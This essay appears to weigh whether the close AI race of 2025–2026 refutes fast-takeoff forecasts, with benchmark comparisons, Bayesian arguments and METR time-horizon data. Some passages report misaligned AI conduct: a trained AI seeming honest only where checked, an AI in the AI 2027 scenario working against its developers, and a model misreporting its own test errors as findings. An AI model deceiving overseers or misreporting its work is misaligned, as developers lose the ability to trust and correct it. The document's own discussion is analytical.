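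This exchange produced a way to test the two views, since Yudkowsky's implied that the world would look fairly normal until shortly before the end, while Christiano's implied that it would become visibly strange first. Sacks inferred from a fairly normal 2025 that the doomers were wrong, but the most pessimistic of them expected a normal year. That year is still only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because someone who thinks no takeoff will ever happen would also have expected it.

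A gradual takeoff can still be very quick. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argued in the 2019 post that even a takeoff this gradual could leave one side able to dominate the world. A few months after publishing it, he noticed an important flaw in one of his main arguments. He admitted the flaw in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and offered an improved version of the argument. He later led the best-known forecast of 2025.

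### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years, much of it told month by month. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote it in a livelier style. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever real company turns out to be ahead.

For the middle of 2025, when Sacks wrote his post, *AI 2027* predicted "stumbling agents", with no AGI and no sudden leap. Companies would advertise AI assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people would use them. Specialised agents for programming and research would begin to change those professions, sometimes saving hours or even days of work. All of these agents would be unreliable, and people would share stories online about tasks the agents had bungled. The best would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

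The speed-up starts in early 2026, when OpenBrain's AI makes the company's research on algorithms 50 per cent faster. By March 2027 the company has an AI that can do any programming task as well as its best engineers, and do it faster and at lower cost. It runs 200,000 copies, but research goes only four times as fast, because coding is not the only thing that limits it. The self-improvement loop takes hold in June 2027, in a chapter called "Self-improving AI". Most human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, and the company makes about a year's progress on algorithms every month. AI as a whole advances about five times as fast as before, because the company's computing power still grows at the normal rate. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027.

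OpenBrain's lead is much shorter than Sacks's summary suggests. The other American companies are three to nine months behind. China's leading company is about six months behind in mid-2026 and only two months behind in August 2027, after Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. The scenario also includes the leapfrogging that Sacks thought a rapid takeoff would make impossible. In early 2026 several competitors, one of them with an open-weight model, match or beat OpenBrain's best released model, and OpenBrain responds with a better one. Later that year, just as the others seem to be catching up again, OpenBrain releases a model that "blows the competition out of the water".

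A short lead can still matter a great deal. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A country that gets them a year before its enemy can win outright during that year, and has a strong temptation to do so.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates (the ones they thought as likely to be too early as too late) were somewhat later. They thought the events the story places in 2027 could plausibly take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Kokotajlo had already moved his own guess to 2028 by the time of his May 2025 interview with the New York Times, Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that by July 2026 his group was campaigning to delay superintelligence until 2040.

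| Forecast | Speed of takeoff | Leading projects | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Weeks or hours | One | Not part of the argument |
| Hanson, 2008 and 2014 | No sudden leap by one project | Many, with innovation spread across the world | Not part of the argument |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably minutes to years, possibly decades | One if fast, one or several if moderate, several if slow | Human-level AI has a sizeable chance by about 2050 |
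| Christiano, 2018 | World economy doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Many | Defined by the order of events |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Nine months from superhuman programmer to superintelligence | One, with rivals two to nine months behind | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |

### What the events of 2025 count against

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario was the least accurate. He imagined one project getting far ahead of the rest of the world before AI had become widely useful. By August 2025 several companies were selling general-purpose models of similar quality, and people were using them every day to write, research and program. Hanson and Christiano had described such an industry much more accurately. One of the companies could still have pulled away later, but it would have had to do so against many competitors and with a great many people watching.

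Some of their predictions had not come true. Hanson had expected the decisive machines to be digital copies of human brains, and machine learning progressed much faster than brain copying did. Christiano's sign of a slow takeoff, a world economy that doubles in four years, had not appeared either. At the usual growth of about 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than twenty years.

The way companies build modern AI also removes one of Bostrom's routes to a sudden takeoff. He had imagined a machine with the understanding of a ten-year-old and an enormous reading speed, which would read the whole Library of Congress within a few weeks and then know far more than any human being. A commenter under Grace's summary asked why such a machine would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to becoming that clever. Developers have done roughly that by training language models on an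 internet's worth of text from the start, so there is no great unread library left to give a human-level model a sudden boost. Bostrom also noted that a system small enough to run on a personal computer could be made thousands of times larger for a million dollars, but a company that already fills data centres with its models has no such cheap step left. These points are better evidence against the very fastest takeoffs than the closeness of benchmark scores, because they concern what would drive such a takeoff. They do not answer the other half of Bostrom's hardware argument, which is that a company with one human-level AI could immediately run a great many copies of it.

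The single-winner story predated Sacks. It was the central worry of the field's founding texts, and it spread well beyond people who feared AI. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, promised "a decisive economic and military advantage" from superintelligence and urged the United States to get there first. *AI 2027* also centres on one company, though the others are close behind. Readers with a general sense of this literature might well have expected a clear leader by 2025, and Sacks was right that there wasn't one.

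Sacks was wrong to treat the events of 2025 as refuting everyone he called a doomer. Those events were almost no evidence against two kinds of forecast. One is a takeoff that starts later, as in *AI 2027*, which described no takeoff in mid-2025. The other is a takeoff in which several companies are close together, as Christiano expected.

### The war that had not come by 1911

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and a critic of Sacks, said that practically nobody had thought AGI more likely than not to arrive by 2025. The claims about AGI in the summer of 2025 sounded to him like those of someone who heard in 1906 that there was an "increasing imminent risk of a great power conflict", noticed in 1911 that no such war had broken out, and declared that the fever dream was fading. The First World War began three years later. His other example was a person who hears in November 2019 that Covid is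 probably coming and decides in February 2020 that it was a false alarm, because nobody they know has caught it.

In both examples, the danger was growing while the skeptic was reassured by the calm. The alliances and arms programmes of 1911 were better evidence about the risk of war than the number of wars so far. A critic could say that, in the same way, Sacks should have looked in August 2025 at whether AI was getting better at AI research.

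The comparison, however, is persuasive partly because everyone knows that the war came. A person who predicts a disaster that never happens can also say, every year, that it is still only 1911. The defence therefore works only for forecasters who say when they would abandon their prediction or what they expect to see in the meantime. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, meets this standard because it predicts particular developments in particular months. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument does not, so the passage of time alone cannot show whether it is true.

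A year without a takeoff should also change a forecast, by an amount that depends on how likely the forecaster had thought a takeoff was in that year. One forecaster might have given a 5 per cent chance of a takeoff by August 2025, a 45 per cent chance of one between then and the end of 2030, and a 50 per cent chance of one later or never. After August 2025 passed without one, that forecaster's chance of a takeoff by the end of 2030 should fall from 50 per cent to about 47. A second forecaster, who had put 40 per cent on the period before August 2025 and 10 per cent on the years to 2030, should drop from 50 per cent to about 17. Sacks's argument works well against the second forecast, but the texts he was dismissing read much more like the first.

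### Losing control without a single leader

These writers worried most that people would lose control of AI, which could happen even if no company was far ahead. Kokotajlo told Douthat that an AI's goals grow out of training that rewards good results, rather than being written in code by its developers. He compared the result to a call-centre worker who seems to want only to solve the customer's problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. An AI trained to produce impressive research, with some honesty training as well, might learn to look honest in the cases its trainers can check. Developers could not easily tell this from real honesty, and the difference would matter more as they handed over more of their work.

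Each step of this could happen at a company that isn't in the lead. Douthat asked whether one or both of the scenario's rival AIs, one American and one Chinese, end up pursuing goals their makers didn't intend, and Kokotajlo agreed. A MIRI researcher who reviewed *AI 2027* expected no clear front-runner in the summer of 2027 but still thought it likely that AI would kill everyone within about six years.

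Competition can make the problem worse. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their newest AI is working against them, and the safety team wants to stop using it. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, and China is only a few months behind, so a pause could cost the United States its lead. With a lead of several years, the company could have stopped to investigate. Having more developers also creates more chances for a mistake. If each of five developers had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of a powerful AI, the chance of at least one losing control would be about 41 per cent.

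Sacks could answer that if one of five companies' strong AIs went wrong, the other four could contain it. That is a serious reply if the failures are independent and the other AIs do what people want. It is much weaker if all five companies train their models in similar ways, because the models could then all have the same fault. A close race spreads power among companies, which was what Sacks most wanted from it, but it does not make their models easier to control.

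## Whether a close race rules out a rapid takeoff

Sacks treated a widening gap between the leading models and the rest as the sign of a takeoff, and by that test none was under way in August 2025. Whether he could also draw a conclusion about 2027 or 2028 depends on how far apart companies would be just before a takeoff.

### A fixed lag and a growing gap

Some measures of capability can double, such as the length of the programming tasks that a model can finish. If the leader doubles such a measure every D months and a follower reaches each level L months after the leader, the leader is always ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

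| Leader's doubling time (D) | Leader's advantage, 3-month lag | Leader's advantage, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The follower's lag is the same throughout each column. The gap grows only because the leader gets more done in those three or six months. While D stays constant, so does the gap. People would therefore see a small, steady gap if no takeoff were ever coming, and they would see the same thing until shortly before a takeoff.

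A small lead could become large quickly. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a follower three months behind is at 71, with both doubling every six months. The leader's doubling time then drops to one month. Three months later the leader is at 800, while the follower, still improving at the old pace, has reached 100. If the follower now speeds up in the same way, the leader stays eight times ahead. If it doesn't, the leader is 45 times ahead after another three months.

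A real acceleration would probably be more gradual, so Sacks could reasonably reply that if AI had been speeding up one company's research by 2025, that company should already have been edging ahead. But a modest speed-up is hard to detect by comparing companies. If the doubling time falls from six months to four, progress is 50% faster, yet with a three-month lag the leader's advantage rises only from a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. And if all the leading companies get a similar speed-up at about the same time, comparing them with one another is a poor way to detect it. Comparing each company with its own past would be better.

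### How far clustering should move a forecast

The same point can be put in probabilities, using invented numbers. Someone gives a 20 per cent chance to a rapid takeoff by 2028. They think the clustering of 2025 was 80 per cent likely if that takeoff is coming and 90 per cent likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their new probability is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 18 per cent, which is about two points lower than before.

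Suppose the same person in August 2025 gave a 5 per cent chance that a takeoff was already under way. Clustering would be surprising in that case, say 10 per cent likely, compared with 90 per cent if no takeoff was under way. Seeing the clustering would then lower the 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. This nearly rules out a takeoff in progress, but the same evidence barely changes the probability of one that starts later.

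The conclusion depends on the 80 per cent figure. A person who expected one project to be far ahead of the world well before the takeoff, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, might have put it at 30 per cent. That person should cut their forecast from 20 per cent to under 8, so Sacks's argument counts strongly against their view. A person who thinks a large lead opens only once the takeoff begins should barely change their forecast.

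### The gaps in 2025

Sacks was right that the leading models were close. The 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, compared models by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Over about a year, the gap between the first and tenth models fell from 11.9 per cent to 5.4 per cent, and the gap between the top two fell from 4.9 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The best closed model led the best open-weight model by 8 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

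Chinese models caught up even faster on some tests. At the end of 2023, the best American models led them by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 24.3 on MATH (competition problems) and 31.6 on HumanEval (short programming exercises). A year later the leads were 0.3, 1.6 and 3.7 points. On MMMU, which uses questions with pictures, the lead shrank only from 13.5 points to 8.1. By then the leaders' scores on the first three tests were close to perfect, so those leads probably shrank partly because the top models had little room left to improve.

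The research group Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the version used in May 2026, Grok 4 scores 147.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 144.7. All three were available when Sacks wrote his post. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5 is about 146 to 158, so Epoch could not say with confidence that GPT-5 was better than Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

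In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best models by three months on average, or about 7 index points. It compared this to the gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier model o3, but in the later version of the index those two models are less than 3 points apart. The models had not changed, so a difference of a few points doesn't mean much.

### The gaps in 2026

The leading companies stayed close through 2026. In the table, their scores for August 2025 and May 2026 come from Epoch's May data, and their scores for October 2026 come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter.

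| Company | August 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | 146.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 156.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Anthropic | 144.7 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 156.2 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 169 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Highest minus lowest | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3 |

Epoch adjusts the scale as new results come in, so the October column isn't exactly comparable with the others. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, had 166 points in an earlier analysis. But the adjustment is small compared with the companies' gains. All three gained roughly 20 points in 14 months, about the difference between GPT-4o in late 2024 and GPT-5, while the spread among them narrowed slightly. Companies can evidently improve a lot while staying close together, so the closeness of the race is a bad guide to how much they will improve next.

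The models were closer still in ratings based on people's votes on their answers. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that in March Anthropic led the Arena ratings with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. These ratings work like chess ratings, so with a 22-point lead over OpenAI, Anthropic would be expected to win about 53 per cent of their comparisons. DeepSeek, with 1,424, would be expected to win about 39 per cent of its comparisons with Anthropic.

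By the end of May, Palihapitiya was telling his *All-In* co-hosts that there was "no single best model anymore" (StationLM, *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips*, 2026, machine transcript). He said Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were almost indistinguishable at the top of the leaderboard. On Epoch's index, however, Sonnet 4.6 was more than 5 points behind GPT-5.5, or about half a year of progress at OpenAI's rate since GPT-5. Whether models look equal therefore depends a good deal on who is judging them and what is being judged.

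**Open-weight models** fell somewhat further behind. Closed models' lead in the Arena ratings had shrunk to 0.5 per cent in August 2024 but was back to 3.3 per cent by March 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points. This method favours open models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins in as few as 5 per cent of Epoch's statistical resamplings. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

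The lag was similar or longer for individual skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in October for cybersecurity. The British government's AI safety institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The studies used different methods, so the longer figures may not mean the lag was growing.

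Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these lags are also a rough guide to the gap between the countries. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, its largest open-weight model, and published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Because Moonshot chose the benchmarks, Kimi K3's losses to Fable 5 are more informative than its wins.

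Kimi K3 also became the first Chinese model to lead the Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on building websites. "This is concerning," Sacks wrote, as reported in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He thought the United States was in danger of losing the race and used the result to argue against regulation. A year earlier, in August 2025, he had found it reassuring that American companies were so close together. The two positions are consistent if his main concern is who holds the technology, but then he is using the closeness of the race to support a different point.

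Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, probably came closer than any other release to opening a lead. It scored 165 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, clearly ahead of the 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, but only slightly ahead of the 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

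This record supports the writer Ramez Naam, who makes a case much like Sacks's. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, Naam argues that "No AI lab keeps a lead for long", and he sees no flywheel, or self-reinforcing advantage, that would let one company dominate the market. He is right to add "as of now", because recursive self-improvement would be such a flywheel. If it had not yet started, both sides would expect to see no flywheel in the market so far.

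### What similar scores can hide

A benchmark cannot separate two models that both get nearly everything right. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A rival could beat the FrontierMath score by at most 2.4 points, however much better it was at mathematics. A rival that made half as many errors would score 98.8 per cent, which most readers would call a tie. Stanford HAI found that tests meant to challenge models for years now last only months.

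Scores also leave out speed. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra succeeded on 72.6 per cent of tasks, modestly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7 per cent. In simulations by OpenAI, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, so Astra would complete about twice as many tasks successfully in a day. For a company that wants to use AI in its own research, that difference in daily output may matter more than the difference in scores.

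Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down Epoch's index when Astra had 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. The specialisation that Sacks noticed in 2025 had therefore persisted, and an overall score could still hide a lead in AI research.

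Companies can also train models specifically to score well on benchmarks. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to fall further behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. It thinks the most likely reason is that the makers of open-weight models push harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. If so, open-weight models are actually more than four months behind.

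### Two models with the same score

Epoch AI ran a useful check on its own index by giving models the kind of work its staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models received 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, studying AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without help. The researchers graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

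Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, although Astra was 3 points ahead on the index. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had handed it in, so a result of 65 per cent is still a failed task. The models may also have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that they are 65 per cent of the way to replacing the staff. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

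The ranking changed within a month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions in November. The two roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. None of the six models in this round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so a company that let its models judge one another would be misled about which was best.

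A 17-point difference between two models that tie on the index is strong evidence that the index misses something employers would care about. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic had opened a general lead, because the study covers few tasks from a single organisation and other tests of professional work rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and AI research, but describes it as bad at software engineering and Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. On the Remote Labor Index, a test using freelance projects that is described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an older model than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Anthropic's own November figures.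 Public models therefore differed more at the end of 2026 than the index suggests, but none was best at everything.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these comparisons cover only the models that companies choose to sell. A company with a much stronger model may have good reasons not to release it, and Epoch names safety, commercial advantage and secrecy from competitors among them. It might instead release a model just good enough to match its rivals. Five companies could then have equal public scores while one was a year ahead in private.

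By August 2025, OpenAI had already announced an experimental reasoning model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 was a different model, so anyone who judged OpenAI's position by GPT-5 alone was leaving out the company's best work.

By late 2026 the gap between private and public models seems to have become large. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Earlier that month, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 quantum computing conjecture by the third day. Such results show that the unreleased models are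 strong, but not which company is ahead. With at least two companies holding back models, the private race may be as close as the public one, and outsiders have no common test to find out.

Linford also writes that evaluators believe Anthropic's pace has doubled. If that is right and its competitors have not sped up as much, Anthropic's lead should begin to grow by Sacks's own test. But it would grow first inside the company, and the public would see it only after a release, perhaps not fully even then.

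Secrecy weakens Sacks's evidence because a close public race does not rule out a private takeoff. But the existence of private models does not make such a takeoff likely. If a critic treats every tie as a sign of something hidden, no public ranking of models could disprove the critic's theory.

### Why rivals stay close

The value of clustering as evidence also depends on its causes, because some of them might stop working once progress accelerated.

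Ideas spread easily. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and competitors learn what is possible from a company's products even if it reveals nothing about its methods. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI reported at the time that it rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the price.

Followers can also learn from the leader's model directly. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Because the stronger model already produces good answers, copying them takes much less effort than discovering them. The developer needs enough of the stronger model's output, but not access to its trained parameters.

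All the leading companies can get a great deal of computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on Nvidia's chips, while Google designs its own and Anthropic uses Amazon's. A company also does not need as much computing power as its rivals to stay near the front. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 took about a sixteenth as many calculations to train as GPT-5. It came out four months after GPT-5 and scored 146.5, within 4 points of GPT-5's score. Grok 4 took more than seven times as many calculations as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower than GPT-5. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for training computation to be the main explanation for the ranking.

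These forces have kept the lag at a few months while models improved quickly, which is a serious point in Sacks's favour. But they operate at the speed of human work. A paper may take months to write, and a researcher who changes jobs needs time to rebuild a method. If AI let the leader do a month's research in a week, an idea that reached a rival three months late would arrive after the leader had done another year's work. If the leader stopped giving outsiders access to its best model, distillation would fail because rivals would have no answers to copy. A chip shortage could also matter more, since a company with more chips could run more AI researchers at once.

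A follower three months behind may still reach the same acceleration about three months later through its own work, even if nothing more leaks from the leader. The lag would then stay fixed, and several companies would go through the takeoff one after another, as Christiano expected. The gap in capability would still be much wider while it lasted. Whether three months would be enough for the leader to shut the others out depends as much on the power its lead gives it as on the speed of the takeoff.

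### Spread-out power is a separate question

Sacks used the close race to argue that no rapid takeoff was coming into view and that power over AI was spread out. Axios took the second claim as the main message of his August post, and the evidence supports that claim better. Showing that power is spread out today requires only evidence that several companies now have comparable models, not a forecast.

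Sacks's conclusions about timing and power could each be true without the other. Three companies might reach superintelligence within weeks of one another, which would make him right about power but wrong about timing. Or progress might slow while an investment slump left only one company able to afford the next model, in which case he would be right only about timing.

Similar scores also don't determine who may use the models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, and either refused those it flagged or passed them to a weaker model. There are good safety reasons for this, but it means a private company decides who gets some of the most valuable abilities. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* called such decisions "a new form of power". Competition limits that power only if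 a rival will sell what the first company withholds, so a close race does little for customers if all the leading companies withhold the same abilities.

Open-weight models, Sacks's answer to this danger, give users some protection. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. But the amount of protection depends on how fast the leading model improves. If its capability doubles every six months, an open model six months behind has half its capability. If it doubled every month, an open model with the same lag would have a sixty-fourth. Open models would therefore protect users least during a takeoff, when Sacks would have most reason to want that protection.

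## Whether GPT-5 showed that progress was slowing

GPT-5 was only modestly better than the best model before it, and many people concluded that AI was improving more slowly. The improvement could also be small because OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3, its previous best reasoning model. GPT-4, its predecessor in name, had come out 29 months before GPT-5, and progress looks very different when measured from that model.

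### Several models under one name

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the answer needs tools such as web search, and explicit requests like "think hard about this". Subscribers to the most expensive plan also got GPT-5 Pro, which reasons for longer.

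Many people at launch therefore used a weaker GPT-5 than the one in OpenAI's charts. OpenAI had tested its models at a high reasoning-effort setting, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience, and users whose questions went to the fast model got weaker performance. Free users could wait several days for full reasoning, and those who reached their usage limit were moved to a smaller "mini" model. The router also broke down for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much dumber. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, o3 and other older models from ChatGPT's menu, so people who disliked GPT-5 could not easily switch back. Altman later admitted that the company had mishandled parts of the launch.

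First impressions from that week are poor evidence of what GPT-5 could do at its best, but better evidence of what OpenAI was trying to build. Altman wrote that the company could release much smarter models but had aimed mainly to make GPT-5 useful and affordable for a mass audience. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 Thinking did better than o3 while producing 50 to 80 per cent fewer tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model reasons and answers. Developers pay for each token, so this was an improvement even where scores hardly changed.

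### GPT-5 against o3

The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). They are percentages, with every model at high reasoning effort.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 69.1 | 71.0 | 74.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.9 | 91.1 | 94.6 |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 15.8 | 22.1 | 26.3 |
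| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.3 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 20.2 | 16.7 | 24.8 |

Most of these gains are a few points. Two are larger than they look, because GPT-5 made about half as many errors as o3 on AIME and solved two-thirds more FrontierMath problems than o3 did. GPT-5 mini, which cost developers a fifth as much as GPT-5, beat o3 on three of the five tests.

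The biggest improvements were in reliability. On FActScore, which checks the facts in a model's answers, the share of false claims fell from 23.5 per cent for o3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-5. On a simulated telecoms help desk, GPT-5 completed 96.7 per cent of the tasks and o3 completed 58.2 per cent. But GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 on the airline version of the same test, so the telecoms result is weak evidence that GPT-5 was better at customer service in general.

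OpenAI calculated GPT-5's coding score without 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because they did not run reliably on its systems. Counting all 23 as failures would be too harsh, but it would lower the score to about 71.5 per cent. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* puts Claude Opus 4.1 at 74.5 per cent, so GPT-5's lead over Anthropic's model was too small to be meaningful.

Outside testers disagreed about how good GPT-5 was. According to Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, it came first in every category on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and first on a composite of benchmarks by the firm Artificial Analysis. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that it trailed xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and that the consensus among testers he trusted was "incremental improvement". One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, did not find it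 noticeably better for mathematical work, despite the large rise in its FrontierMath score. The two results are compatible, because a model can solve many more exam-style problems and still be little more help with the problems one mathematician is working on.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4

Comparing GPT-5 with the original GPT-4 is harder, because few tests suit both. The questions that GPT-4 could answer in 2023 had become too easy by 2025, and FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 did not exist when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI's table has no scores for the original GPT-4, but it includes GPT-4.1, a much improved model from April 2025 that answers without first reasoning at length. GPT-4.1 scored 46.4 per cent on AIME and 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which is 48 and 20 points below GPT-5. GPT-5's gains over the 2023 model were almost certainly larger.

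GPQA Diamond gives a rough idea of the change since 2023. Its questions have four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. Epoch AI lists a score of 35 per cent for Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months after GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 85.7 per cent, about six times as far above the guessing rate as Claude 2.

Epoch AI also compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements in both. For each step, it chose benchmarks that were prominent at the time and that the older model had struggled with. This choice made large gains likely in both cases, so the comparison is better evidence that the two steps were similar than of how big they were. To compare all three generations on one scale, Epoch used a measure on which models take longer to reach the maximum score.

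### How METR measures a time horizon

That measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The model is usually much faster.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Finding and fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

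To get these times, METR had professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It estimated times for the rest of the tasks. It then gave each AI model about eight attempts at every task, with the same tools the professionals had, and scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

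p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the time horizon. METR reports that GPT-5 has a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent chance on tasks that take 26 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.83, which gives GPT-5 about a 90 per cent chance on a ten-minute task and a 26 per cent chance on an eight-hour one.

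The researchers plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every 212 days, or seven months, with a 95 per cent range of 171 to 249 days. It seemed to double faster among the models of 2024 and early 2025, closer to every four months, but there were too few of them to be sure.

### GPT-5 on the trend

The table gives METR's estimates in minutes, with 95 per cent ranges. The last column comes from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and retested some of the models.

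| Model | Released | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
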